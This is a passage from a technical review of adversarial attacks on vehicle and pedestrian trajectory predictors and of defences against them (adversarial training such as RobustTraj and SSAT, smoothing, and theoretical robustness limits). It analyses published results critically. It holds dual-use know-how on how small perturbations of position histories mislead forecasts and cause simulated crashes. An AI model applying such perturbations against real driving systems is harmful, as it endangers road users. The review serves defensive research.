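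In a similar experiment in *AdvDO*, with the same type of planner and an undefended AgentFormer, the attack caused collisions in 7 of 150 scenes and drove the vehicle off the road in 23. A fair comparison would run the defended and undefended models on all 150 scenes and count every accident. Cao and colleagues claim that RobustTraj reduces serious accidents, including driving off the road, by 100%, but they give planner results only for collisions. The other vehicles in these simulations replay recorded paths and can't brake or swerve, so some of the crashes might not have happened if those vehicles could react.

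## Whether the protection extends to attacks not used in training

Zhang and colleagues rejected adversarial training in 2022, citing the computation it required and its poor generality across attack goals. Computation is less of an obstacle with RobustTraj's two-step attack, which needs about three passes through the network per update, compared with one for an unattacked input. Poor generality is the more serious objection, since nobody knows in advance which attack a car will meet. Later experiments support this objection for some attacks and contradict it for others.

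### Training on one attack and testing on another

Jiao and colleagues trained one version of a predictor against each of three attacks and tested every version against all three. The attacks were the ADE attack, a lateral attack that pushes the forecast to the right, and a longitudinal attack that pushes it forward. The predictor was built on LaneGCN, a network that encodes lanes as well as vehicle movements. On Argoverse 1, a set of urban driving recordings, it received two seconds of history and forecast the next three. The attack budget was 1 m in both training and testing.

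These are the errors after standard adversarial training, which corrects only the predicted path. Each column uses the measure that its attack maximises.

| Trained on | ADE attack | Lateral attack | Longitudinal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 5.17 m | 1.58 m | 3.59 m |
| ADE attack | 3.76 m | 0.83 m | 2.66 m |
| Lateral attack | 4.28 m | 0.59 m | 3.01 m |
| Longitudinal attack | 3.33 m | 0.60 m | 1.64 m |

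Lateral training fits Zhang and colleagues' objection, since it reduced the lateral error by 63% but the longitudinal error by only 16%. But longitudinal training reduced the lateral error almost exactly as much as lateral training did, and it protected against the ADE attack better than training on the ADE attack itself, both of which contradict the objection.

That last result is odd because the ADE attack is close to the inner step of the min-max formula, so training on it should give the lowest error under that attack, at least on the training scenes. One likely reason is that most of the error an attack can cause lies along the road. The undefended model's forecast moved 3.59 m forward under the longitudinal attack and only 1.58 m sideways under the lateral one, so a model that resists the longitudinal attack is already protected against most of the error. But the ADE attack can also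 push forecasts along the road, and training on it still left a longitudinal error of 2.66 m.

The gradients may explain the rest. For a forecast of $T$ steps, the derivatives of the directional error and the ADE with respect to one predicted position are

$$\frac{\partial D_u}{\partial \hat{Y}_t} = \frac{u_t}{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{ADE}}{\partial \hat{Y}_t} = \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\hat{Y}_t - Y_t}{\lVert \hat{Y}_t - Y_t \rVert}.$$

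The directional attack always pushes the forecast in the same direction, while the ADE attack pushes each position further in whatever direction it is already wrong. If the clean forecast falls 20 cm short, the search starts by making it fall shorter, even if pushing it forward would eventually do more damage. PGD may then stop at a weaker perturbation, so that the model trains on easier examples. Restarting the search from several random points would test this.

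The training procedure could also give more weight to longitudinal attacks. Jiao and colleagues update the model only when the attacked forecast's error exceeds a threshold. Lateral attacks cause smaller errors, so they probably trigger fewer updates.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. The paper gives one figure per combination, and it reports the longitudinal error of what seems to be the same undefended model as 3.33 m in one comparison and 3.59 m in another. Given that 0.26 m discrepancy, the 0.43 m advantage of longitudinal training under the ADE attack isn't decisive. The gap between 3.01 m and 1.64 m under the longitudinal attack is much harder to attribute to chance.

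The experiment also leaves out leftward and rearward attacks. The directional errors are signed averages, so a model trained against pushes to the right could lower this error by shifting its forecasts to the left. A leftward attack on the same model would reveal such a shift.

### How SSAT works

Jiao and colleagues designed semi-supervised semantics-guided adversarial training (SSAT) to protect against a wider range of attacks. It corrects both the predicted path and some quantities inside the network that describe how the car is being driven.

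An encoder compresses the LaneGCN features into a latent space with three parts. One number represents the time headway, which is the time between successive vehicles passing the same point. A label represents the direction as straight ahead, left or right, where left and right include turns and lane changes. The remaining numbers represent everything else. A decoder then turns all three parts into a predicted path.

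Each part of the encoder's output has to follow a chosen distribution, which is categorical for the direction, log-normal for the headway and normal for the remainder. Jiao and colleagues fitted the headway distribution to Argoverse 1, with $\mu = 0.0682$ and $\sigma = 0.647$. If the unit is seconds, the median headway is 1.07 s and 95% of headways lie between about 0.3 and 3.8 s. For each part, a small network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's outputs from random samples of the chosen distribution, while the encoder learns to produce outputs that the discriminator can't tell apart from those samples. This design is called an adversarial autoencoder, where "adversarial" refers to the contest between the networks, not to attacks on the input.

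The model first trains on clean data, so SSAT is a form of adversarial fine-tuning. For each scene, the program then does the following:

1. It runs PGD on one vehicle's history and leaves the other vehicles unchanged.
2. If the error of the resulting forecast is below the threshold, it skips the scene.
3. Otherwise, it updates the weights to bring the path closer to the recorded future, and the headway and direction closer to their labels from the clean recording.
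4. If the attack changed the most probable direction, it gives the label loss more weight in that update.

The label loss is

$$L_{\text{semi}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{3} g_c \log z_c + (g_{\text{lon}} - z_{\text{lon}})^2,$$

where $g$ denotes the labels and $z$ the encoder's outputs under attack. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct direction from 0.9 to 0.2. The first term rises from 0.11 to 1.61, even before the extra weight. The method is semi-supervised because many scenes have no labels. A headway label requires an observable interaction with a vehicle in front, and only vehicles with a clear intention over a long enough period get a direction label.

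Jiao and colleagues expect this structure to separate the effects of an attack. A perturbation aimed at the car's apparent speed should change other parts of the latent space but not the direction, so the model should better handle combinations that were not in its training data.

### What the labels contributed

SSAT had a lower error than standard adversarial training in eight of the nine combinations of training and test attack, and the same error in the ninth. Jiao and colleagues also trained a version with the same encoder and discriminators but no labels. Each cell below gives the error without labels, followed by the error with them.

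| Trained on | ADE attack | Lateral attack | Longitudinal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE attack | 3.48 → 3.24 m | 0.74 → 0.73 m | 1.49 → 1.45 m |
| Lateral attack | 4.11 → 4.02 m | 0.69 → 0.59 m | 2.54 → 2.52 m |
| Longitudinal attack | 3.40 → 3.28 m | 0.61 → 0.52 m | 1.49 → 1.30 m |

SSAT's largest gain on an unseen attack came from training on the ADE attack and testing on the longitudinal one, where the error was 1.45 m instead of 2.66 m. The version without labels reached 1.49 m, so the labels contributed only 0.04 m of the 1.21 m improvement. Although the labels were meant to improve generalisation, they helped more against the attack used in training, reducing the error by 0.10 to 0.24 m, compared with 0.01 to 0.12 m for unseen attacks. The encoder's structure seems to account for most of the protection against unseen attacks, although the version without labels did slightly worse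 than standard training in three of the nine combinations.

The structure gives no protection without adversarial training. Before that training, the SSAT model's error under the ADE attack was 5.16 m, against 5.17 m for the ordinary model, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary model under the two directional attacks. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* reports a similar result for a different kind of model. Training a driving model against a discriminator, to make its paths resemble those of human drivers, gave no consistent robustness to PGD.

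It's still unclear which property of the encoder matters. The encoder compresses the information, which may filter out small disturbances, and it also imposes the three distributions. Testing a version that compressed the features equally but had no discriminators would separate the two effects.

### Results on three datasets, and MixUp

Jiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on Argoverse 2 and Apolloscape. Each figure for the defended models is an average over three models, each trained on a different one of the three attacks. Under any given attack, two of the three models were therefore trained on a different attack, so the averages are a reasonable summary of generalisation, at least among these three attacks. All errors are in metres.

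| Dataset and training | ADE attack | Lateral attack | Longitudinal attack | Clean ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1, clean data only | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 | 1.43 |
| Argoverse 1, standard adversarial | 3.79 | 0.67 | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Argoverse 1, SSAT | 3.51 | 0.61 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Argoverse 1, MixUp-SSAT | 3.73 | 0.72 | 2.13 | 1.64 |
| Argoverse 2, clean data only | 4.52 | 1.27 | 3.17 | 0.79 |
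| Argoverse 2, standard adversarial | 3.67 | 0.64 | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| Argoverse 2, SSAT | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| Argoverse 2, MixUp-SSAT | 3.33 | 0.51 | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| Apolloscape, clean data only | 3.93 | 1.54 | 3.42 | 1.78 |
| Apolloscape, standard adversarial | 3.68 | 1.15 | 3.05 | 1.87 |
| Apolloscape, SSAT | 2.90 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 1.87 |
| Apolloscape, MixUp-SSAT | 3.17 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 1.86 |

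SSAT did better than standard adversarial training under every attack on every dataset. Jiao and colleagues say it reduces errors by 32–73%, but the reduction under the ADE attack on Apolloscape is only 26%.

The advantage was largest on Apolloscape, partly because standard adversarial training reduced the error under the ADE attack by only 6% there. A data-augmentation method that used no attacks did better under all three attacks, with errors of 3.53, 0.54 and 3.02 m. It generated extra histories by adding random noise to the latent representations of real ones. Its clean error was much higher, at 2.24 m, so it wasn't a better defence overall. But it shows that, on at least one dataset, varied data can protect a model as much as examples aimed at its weaknesses.

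SSAT raised the clean error by 22% on Argoverse 1, 52% on Argoverse 2 and 5% on Apolloscape. Jiao and colleagues tried to recover some of this accuracy with MixUp-SSAT. MixUp normally trains a model on weighted averages of two examples, and they used it to combine attacked and clean scenes, with a mixing ratio of 2 in these results. On Argoverse 2, this lowered the clean error from 1.20 m to 1.07 m but lost about a third of SSAT's gain against the ADE attack. On Apolloscape, the clean error hardly changed, while all three errors under attack rose.

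If MixUp averages a scene with its own attacked version, the input becomes $X + \lambda\delta$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Training on this input is the same as training with a smaller perturbation, which would explain why most of the results lie between those of SSAT and the undefended model.

### Larger budgets and physical limits

The three attacks in these experiments have different goals but the same budget. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested with a 1 m budget, and Cao and colleagues trained a separate RobustTraj model for each budget they tested. Apart from the one scene that Saadatnejad and colleagues used as an illustration, these experiments don't show how an adversarially trained predictor performs when the perturbation exceeds the training budget.

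Results for undefended models suggest that extrapolating would be risky. Schumann and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ with three budgets on two sets of recordings:

| Recordings | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turns in a simulator | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 0.84 m | 2.06 m |
| German roundabouts | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 5.56 m | 6.34 m |

On the left turns, doubling the budget from 0.5 m to 1 m quadrupled the added error. On the roundabouts, the smallest budget already caused 78% of the damage. A test at one budget would give a poor estimate of the error at another, and the same may well be true of defended models.

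Among attacks not used in training, only physically constrained ones have useful results. Under Zhang and colleagues' attack, RobustTraj reduced the error of AgentFormer and Social-GAN, while plain adversarial training raised it above that of the undefended models. The results for the smaller mini-AgentFormer were similar, except that at 1 m plain adversarial training lowered its error slightly, from 4.61 m to 4.46 m.

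Even so, the protection from plain adversarial training carried over to this attack. With a 1 m budget, the attack added 1.48 m to the error of the undefended AgentFormer but only 0.96 m to that of the adversarially trained one. Across the three models and two budgets, training reduced the added error by 34% to 66%. This reduction was usually too small to make up for the accuracy lost on clean data.

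Evidence on more realistic attacks is thin. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues measured the gain against the same realistic attack they trained on. The attack from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* also accounts for the altered car's future. Schumann and colleagues tested it on smoothed models but not on adversarially trained ones.

### Attacks that see only the model's outputs

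PGD needs the model's gradients, which an outside attacker may not have. The 2025 review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* notes that much of the research on trajectory predictors assumes full access to the model. It calls for more work on attackers who can see only the model's outputs.

DTP-Attack, a 2026 method from Li and colleagues, belongs to this second group. It is a decision-based attack, which uses only a yes-or-no answer to whether a forecast meets the attacker's goal, such as a false manoeuvre or a large error. Li and colleagues tested it on Trajectron++ and GRIP++, with 100 scenes from each dataset. Attempts to induce a false manoeuvre succeeded 76–81% of the time against the models without a road map and 41% of the time against the version of Trajectron++ with one. These rates include only altered paths that satisfy a model of vehicle motion.

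On Apolloscape, the attack on general accuracy raised the miss rate of Trajectron++ from 3% to 55% and that of GRIP++ from 8% to 61%. The average perturbation was below 0.45 m on both datasets. The reported increases in error are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the target error that the attacker sets. The experiments also allowed 1,000 queries per scene, which is realistic for an attacker who has a copy of the predictor but much less realistic for one driving past a real car.

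Li and colleagues tested only undefended models and leave defences to future work. There seems to be no published test of an adversarially trained predictor against DTP-Attack. Such a test would be informative because the attack's average perturbation is well within the 1 m budget used for training. A model that resisted every perturbation within that budget should resist most of the attack's perturbations too. If the attack still succeeded, PGD had probably missed dangerous perturbations during training.

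Searching for attacks without gradients is unusually practical for trajectories. Zhang and colleagues found that a search using only the model's outputs did about as much damage to undefended predictors as their gradient attack. They attribute this to the small number of inputs. An Apolloscape history has six positions, so the attacker chooses only 12 numbers, while even a small image has hundreds of pixels. It would therefore be easy to test a defended model with both kinds of search. If the search without gradients did clearly more damage, some of the defence's apparent strength would come from misleading gradients.

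Other attacks alter inputs that none of these training methods covered. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* tested three models that ran live in a test car and forecast its path but did not control it. The models took 97 numbers as input, including the car's speed, the curvature of the lane and the size and type of nearby objects, and PGD could change any of them by up to 0.05. The attack raised the final error from less than 0.1 m to between 5.3 and 8.0 m. Training on shifted positions may not help much against an attack that changes the apparent shape of the road.

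### Why the attack must be adapted to the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and computes a new attack against the defended model. A test without such an attack may show only that the model's weaknesses have moved.

The simple pedestrian predictors from earlier make this easy to see. With a budget of 0.2 m, the worst attack on the one that extends the last observed step moves $X_9$ and $X_8$ in opposite directions and shifts the twelfth predicted position by 5 m. Suppose the defence is to estimate velocity from the whole history instead:

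$$\hat{Y}_{12} = X_9 + 12\,\frac{X_9 - X_1}{8} = 2.5\,X_9 - 1.5\,X_1.$$

The old attack now shifts the forecast by only 0.5 m, because $X_8$ no longer matters. An adaptive attacker would move $X_1$ instead and shift the forecast by 0.8 m. The defence is still very good in this example, but testing with only the old attack underestimates the remaining error by more than a third. With a neural network, the difference between the two attacks could be much larger, and nobody can work it out by hand.

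Zhang and colleagues tested each of their defences against an attacker who had full knowledge of it, and computed gradients through the step that smooths the trajectories. Jiao and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows the whole system. But if SSAT's decoder received only the most probable direction, small changes to the history would usually leave that direction the same, and PGD would get no gradient through that part of the model. An adaptive attack should therefore use the probabilities of the three directions, or aim directly at changing the most probable one.

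An adaptive attacker can also choose the attack's goal, so one way to judge a defence is by the attack that keeps the largest share of its original effect. After standard training on the longitudinal attack, this is the ADE attack, which still causes 64% of the error it caused in the undefended model. The largest share is also 64% after SSAT on the same attack, so SSAT's better results against the directional attacks make no difference by this measure. SSAT does lower the largest share for the other two training attacks, from 74% to 63% for ADE and from 84% to 78% for lateral.

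A natural answer to Zhang and colleagues' objection would be to train on several goals at once. For each scene, the program could compute one perturbation $\delta_g$ per goal $g$ and train on the most damaging:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{g} \; L(\theta, X + \delta_g, Y)\Big].$$

Jiao and colleagues trained on each attack goal separately, so their results don't show how well training on the goals together would work. With three goals and two gradient steps for each, combined training would take six steps per scene, far fewer than the 100 that Zhang and colleagues allowed for a single attack.

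## Why accuracy on clean data falls

Adversarial training made all of these predictors less accurate on clean data, but by very different amounts. The table compares each one with the same predictor before adversarial training.

| Training | Predictor and data | Budget | ADE on clean data | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on S-ATTack | Directional Pooling, pedestrians | 3 cm | +5% | collision rate −61% |
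| Plain adversarial training | AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1 m | +38% | ADE −21% |
| RobustTraj | AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1 m | +5% | ADE −67% |
| Plain adversarial training | LaneGCN, Argoverse 1 | 1 m | +17% | ADE −27% |
| SSAT | LaneGCN, Argoverse 1 | 1 m | +22% | ADE −32% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their budgets, datasets and measures differ. The first row gives collisions under a much smaller attack, and the AgentFormer rows use only the best of five forecasts. Equal percentages can also mean different distances, because 5% is 3 cm for the pedestrian model and 9 cm for AgentFormer.

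The last two rows may understate how much adversarial training raises clean error. Jiao and colleagues report a clean error of 1.32 m for LaneGCN in one comparison and 1.43 m for the "original model" in another. The "original model" has errors under the two directional attacks that match those of LaneGCN with the SSAT encoder attached, and the encoder slightly reduces accuracy. Relative to 1.32 m, the increase would be 27% for plain adversarial training and 33% for SSAT.

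Some of the drop in accuracy comes from training on altered histories of any kind. When Jiao and colleagues trained on random perturbations of up to 1 m, the clean error rose by 8% on Argoverse 1, 23% on Argoverse 2 and 13% on Apolloscape. In the pedestrian experiment, however, fine-tuning on random noise did not change the clean error.

### Explanations from general theory

Adversarially trained image classifiers also lose clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which this loss is unavoidable. A classifier must predict a label $y$, which is +1 or −1. One input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ other inputs is $\eta y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large, each of these inputs is almost useless on its own, but their average has the same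 sign as $y$ more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every input by $2\eta$ reverses that average, and accuracy falls below 1%. With 10,000 weak inputs, the necessary shift is only 0.06. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much training data it gets.

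In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on clean images when there were few training examples, but reduced it when there were many. Mixing clean images into the training batches, as the pedestrian experiment did with clean scenes, didn't eliminate the drop in accuracy.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a "boundary error", which comes from correctly classified examples that a small perturbation can push into the wrong class. Their training method, TRADES, treats the two parts separately. In the notation for trajectories, it minimises

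$$L\big(f(X), Y\big) + \frac{1}{t} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f(X+\delta), f(X)\big).$$

The first term compares the clean forecast with the recorded future. The second measures how far the attack moves the forecast, and $t$ sets the balance between them. The formula needs only a distance between two forecasts, although Jiao and colleagues list TRADES among the defences that don't apply to trajectories or work poorly on them, partly because trajectories have no class labels. Peng and Yang (2025) proved in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* that, with squared error and $t = 1$, the formula is equivalent up to constant factors to the standard measure of robust error in regression. For trajectories, the formula would also avoid using the recorded future as the right answer for an altered history, but it would still penalise the model for responding to the alteration.

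Another explanation is limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every added training example has the right answer. Suppose a linear model has two unknown coefficients, whose true values are 1 and 0. Without data about them, the usual method of choosing the smallest coefficients that fit sets both to 0. An added example that reveals only their sum changes both to 0.5, which moves the first closer to its true value and the second further away. The total error rises if the second input has more than three times the variance of the first.

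On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. They also proved that in linear regression, one can avoid the loss by using the ordinary model's predictions on extra unlabelled inputs as training targets. In forecasting, a longer recording already contains the true future path, so the nearest equivalent is to collect more recordings. *STEP* found that three predictors were more robust after training on a larger dataset, but this doesn't show whether more recordings would reduce the loss, because the models trained on that dataset were the least accurate without an attack.

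A more basic obstacle to applying this explanation here is that Raghunathan and colleagues assume the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, which often isn't true for trajectories.

Recent theory supports both views, depending on the task. For two-class classifiers with no restriction on their shape, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that adversarial training moves the boundary between the classes by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is smooth. With finite data, however, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{1.5d}$ for $d$ inputs. For the 18 numbers in a pedestrian's history and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{27}$ examples, ignoring constants. *Adversarially Trained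 Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in its setting, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states only that the trade-off exists for some distributions.

Trajectory prediction is a regression problem, so results on regression are more directly relevant. For $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, Peng and Yang found that the best achievable squared error under attack is of the order

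$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that the true relationship is smoother. The second term is the ordinary error and shrinks with more data. The first term doesn't. In an earlier paper, *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024), they identified the attack term as the largest change in the true answer that a perturbation within the budget can cause. This is a serious problem for trajectories, where moving the last position by a few centimetres can change the right forecast by half a metre.

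Some robustness may still be possible without losing clean accuracy. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that models which fit noisy training data exactly are less robust than they need to be. If a pedestrian in the training set turned round for no visible reason, a predictor that fits this example exactly makes a strange forecast for a small region of similar histories, and an attacker can move nearby histories into that region. More data can make this worse by adding more such regions. Exact fitting isn't necessary for good clean accuracy, so a predictor that stopped doing it could become more robust without becoming less accurate.

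### The cost of a slower response

The calculations from here on don't come from the papers. They use simple predictors for which one can work out the worst attack exactly.

The rule that extends a pedestrian's last observed step has a worst-case error of $25\varepsilon$ twelve steps ahead. A more cautious rule fits a straight line to all nine observed positions by least squares and extends that. Number the positions $t = 1, \dots, 9$. Their mean is 5 and their squared distances from it add up to 60, so the forecast for $t = 21$ is

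$$\hat{Y}_{12} = \sum_{t=1}^{9} w_t X_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{9} + \frac{(21-5)(t-5)}{60}.$$

The worst attack moves each position by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The absolute weights add up to 5.4, so the forecast moves by at most $5.4\varepsilon$. With a budget of 20 cm, the forecast moves by at most 1.1 m instead of 5 m.

Suppose that a pedestrian's velocity really changes by 0.2 m per step just before the last observation and then stays at the new value. At half a metre per step, a sideways change of this size is a turn of about 22 degrees. After twelve more steps, the pedestrian is $13 \times 0.2 = 2.6$ m from where the old course would have led. The rule that extends the last step predicts this position exactly. The fitted line gives the last position a weight of 1.18, so its prediction moves by only $1.18 \times 0.2 = 0.24$ m and misses by about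 2.4 m.

Averaging the two forecasts gives a compromise, with a worst-case error of $14.3\varepsilon$ and a miss of 1.2 m after the turn. Within this family, more robust rules always respond more slowly to real changes.

Whether the slower response raises the average error depends on how people walk and how accurately the sensors measure them. If each coordinate has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the error in the final forecast is 35 cm for the last-step rule and 4 cm for the fitted line. The fitted line would therefore do better on noisy recordings of people who walk straight, while the last-step rule would do better on accurate recordings of people who turn.

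A small rise in average error can also come from large errors in a few scenes. In the experiment by Saadatnejad and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the pedestrian model's final error by 5 cm. An extra error of 2.4 m in about one scene in fifty would account for that increase, and those would be the scenes in which someone had just turned or changed speed. The published averages can't show whether this happened.

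Neural networks can ignore small deviations and respond to large ones instead of using a fixed compromise, which should work well when the budget is small. A perturbation of 3 cm can't disguise a 20 cm change in the last position, so a network could resist the attack and still recognise the turn. From a budget of 10 cm, this is no longer possible. An attacker can move the last position of a pedestrian who walks straight by 10 cm towards the turn, and that of a pedestrian who turns by 10 cm back towards the straight path, which makes the two histories identical.

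### Two histories that one altered input fits

The pedestrian example leads to a limit that no training can remove. Suppose that two recorded histories $X$ and $X'$ are nowhere more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The history halfway between them is then within the budget of both, so the attacker can show the predictor the same input in either case. If the predictor outputs a single forecast $\hat{Y}$, the triangle inequality gives

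$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{Y} - Y \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{Y} - Y' \rVert \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert.$$

If the two cases are equally common, the average error is at least half the gap between their futures. This also holds for the ADE, which averages such distances over time. If each history has several possible futures, the limit still holds with $Y$ and $Y'$ as the average futures. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses the same idea for classifiers. Two examples from different classes are called "adversarially indistinguishable" if the attacker can turn both into the same input, in which case any classifier gets at least one wrong.

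In the usual nuScenes setting for vehicles, the predictor receives four positions half a second apart, which cover 1.5 seconds, and forecasts the next six seconds. Over that history, a real car driving at 11.3 m/s can start 1 m behind an imagined car that drives straight ahead at a steady 10 m/s and end 1 m ahead of it. A real car driving at 8.7 m/s can start 1 m ahead and end 1 m behind. Both are ordinary city speeds. With a budget of 1 m, an attacker can make either real car's history look exactly like that of the imagined car. Limits on acceleration don't prevent this, because the altered history shows perfectly steady driving.

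Six seconds later, the faster car is 9 m ahead of the imagined car and the slower one is 9 m behind. Each car's distance from the imagined car averages 5.3 m over the twelve predicted positions. If both speeds are equally common, a single forecast must therefore have an average error of at least 5.3 m. With a budget of 0.5 m, this minimum is 2.7 m.

For steady cars with $m$ observed positions and $T$ predicted steps, the general formula is

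$$\text{ADE under attack} \;\ge\; \Big(1 + \frac{T+1}{m-1}\Big)\,\varepsilon.$$

A rule that extends the line from the first observed position to the last reaches this limit exactly. It also predicts steadily moving cars perfectly on clean data, so the limit alone doesn't make a model less accurate on those cars. Accuracy falls on cars that brake or accelerate during the history, because the rule responds too slowly to their change in speed.

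A predictor can lower its error on some cars by accepting a higher error on others. Suppose two steady cars have histories within $\varepsilon$ of each other, so the attacker can turn the second car's history into the first car's unaltered one. The clean error on the first car and the attacked error on the second must add up to at least the gap between their futures, which averages 5.3 m when $\varepsilon$ is 1 m. For a pair with that average gap, if training reduces the attacked error on the second car to 3 m, the clean error on the first is at least 2.3 m.

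These limits assume that both speeds are equally common and that nothing else in the scene shows which one is right. If only one car in ten has the rarer speed, the predictor can favour the common one, and the limit for a 1 m budget falls from 5.3 m to about 1.1 m. Unlike a dataset full of parked cars, one with a wide, fairly even spread of speeds would be close to the equal case, since most cars would have a counterpart 2.7 m/s faster or slower.

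The results for SSAT are consistent with the limits. Its predictors receive 20 positions and forecast 30 on both Argoverse datasets, so the limit is 2.6 m for a 1 m budget. Under the ADE attack, SSAT's error was 3.51 m on Argoverse 1 and 2.67 m on Argoverse 2. On Apolloscape, where the predictors receive six positions and forecast six, the limit is 2.4 m and the error was 2.90 m. The Argoverse 2 error is surprisingly close to its limit, given that the model's error was already 1.20 m on clean data. Either the speeds in that dataset are uneven enough to lower the true limit, or the test attack missed some of the worst perturbations.

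### How RobustTraj could go below the limit

Cao and colleagues report that AgentFormer trained with RobustTraj had an ADE of 2.86 m under attack with a 1 m budget, about half the limit for a single forecast. The final error was 5.48 m, against a limit of 9 m. Doubling the budget from 0.5 m to 1 m doubles both limits but hardly changed the reported error. Their attack could also move both coordinates by the full budget, which would raise the ADE limit to 7.5 m on a road that runs diagonally across the coordinate grid.

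The most likely explanation is that the score counts only the best of five forecasts, so a model that can't tell which speed is right can predict several. In the example, the possible futures at the last step range from 9 m behind the imagined car to 9 m ahead of it. Five forecasts spread evenly across this range would keep the best-of-five ADE within about 1.1 m for any car moving at a steady speed that the attacker could disguise in this way. A reported error of 2.86 m is therefore possible even against a perfect attack.

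The best-forecast term in the training loss encourages this spread. Spreading the forecasts is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it doesn't mean that the model can predict which future is likely. A planner that receives five widely spaced forecasts may have to brake for all of them. The spread could also reduce accuracy on clean data, because using forecasts to cover different speeds leaves fewer to cover different turns. Reporting the error of the most probable forecast and the distance between the five would show how much of RobustTraj's robustness comes from spreading.

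Map information probably explains much less. A map shows where a car can go, but usually not how fast it is going. The mini-AgentFormer has no map, yet its error was 3.82 m, also well below 5.3 m. The full model's error was about a metre lower, but it also has an extra transformer layer, so the map may not account for all of that difference. Other vehicles could be more informative. If the attack changes only one car's history, the unaltered speed of the car in front is a good clue to the attacked car's true speed.

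A weak test attack remains possible as well, because the attack targeted a single forecast while the score counted the best of five.

The two-car example suggests a check that needs no gradients. Each test car gets two altered histories. One shifts the recorded positions in equal steps, from 1 m behind at the start to 1 m ahead at the end, so the car looks slightly too fast. The other reverses the shifts, so the car looks slightly too slow. The car's score is the larger of the model's errors on the two histories. If the model outputs one forecast and the test set has a wide, even spread of steady speeds, the average error must be at least 5.3 m. For RobustTraj, a best-of-five error clearly above 2.86 m would show that the published attack was too weak. If the best-of-five error stayed low while the most probable forecast was off by five metres or more, spreading the forecasts would explain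 the low error.

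## Smoothing and guaranteed bounds as alternatives

Adversarial training changes a predictor's weights. Other defences can be added to a trained model, either by filtering the history before it reaches the model or by running the model on many noisy copies of the history and combining the forecasts. Filtering gives modest protection, which shrinks when the attacker accounts for the filter. Combining noisy forecasts can protect a model better and can provide guaranteed bounds, but these bounds are wide and the pedestrian results cover only small perturbations.

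### Filtering the history

Attacked paths are often jagged, so smoothing them is an obvious remedy. Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to the attacked path before giving it to Directional Pooling. This cut the S-ATTack collision rate from 88.0% to 61.6%. When they also smoothed the perturbation after each round of the attack, the rate rose to 72.0%, reversing about 40% of the reduction. They don't report how the filter affects accuracy on clean data.

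The filter is weak partly because a fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients for only nine positions, so it follows the data closely, especially at the ends. If an attack moves the last position by 4 cm, the fitted last position still moves by 3.8 cm. For the simple predictor that extends the last observed step, the attack that shifts the unfiltered forecast by $25\varepsilon$ twelve steps ahead shifts the filtered one by $15.6\varepsilon$. But an attacker who knows about the fit can choose shifts at all nine positions that move the filtered forecast by $31.9\varepsilon$, which is worse than having no filter. Those shifts are jagged, and the adaptive attack in the experiment considered only smooth ones, so 72.0% may be an underestimate.

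For vehicles, Zhang and colleagues used a simple linear smoother and gave the attacker full knowledge of it. Smoothing every history at test time reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the clean error by 28%, because the model had been trained on unsmoothed paths. They then smoothed only histories with unusually variable acceleration, which reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the clean error by 6%. This acceleration test caught 88% of attacked histories but also flagged 27% of normal ones. If one history in a thousand were attacked, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. That many false alarms may be acceptable if they only trigger smoothing, but not if they make the car brake.

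Adding smoothing during training, together with random perturbations of the training data, reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised the clean error by 11%. In the false lane change described earlier, the defence reduced the leftward error from 1.27 m to 0.91 m and the braking from 12 to 6 m/s².

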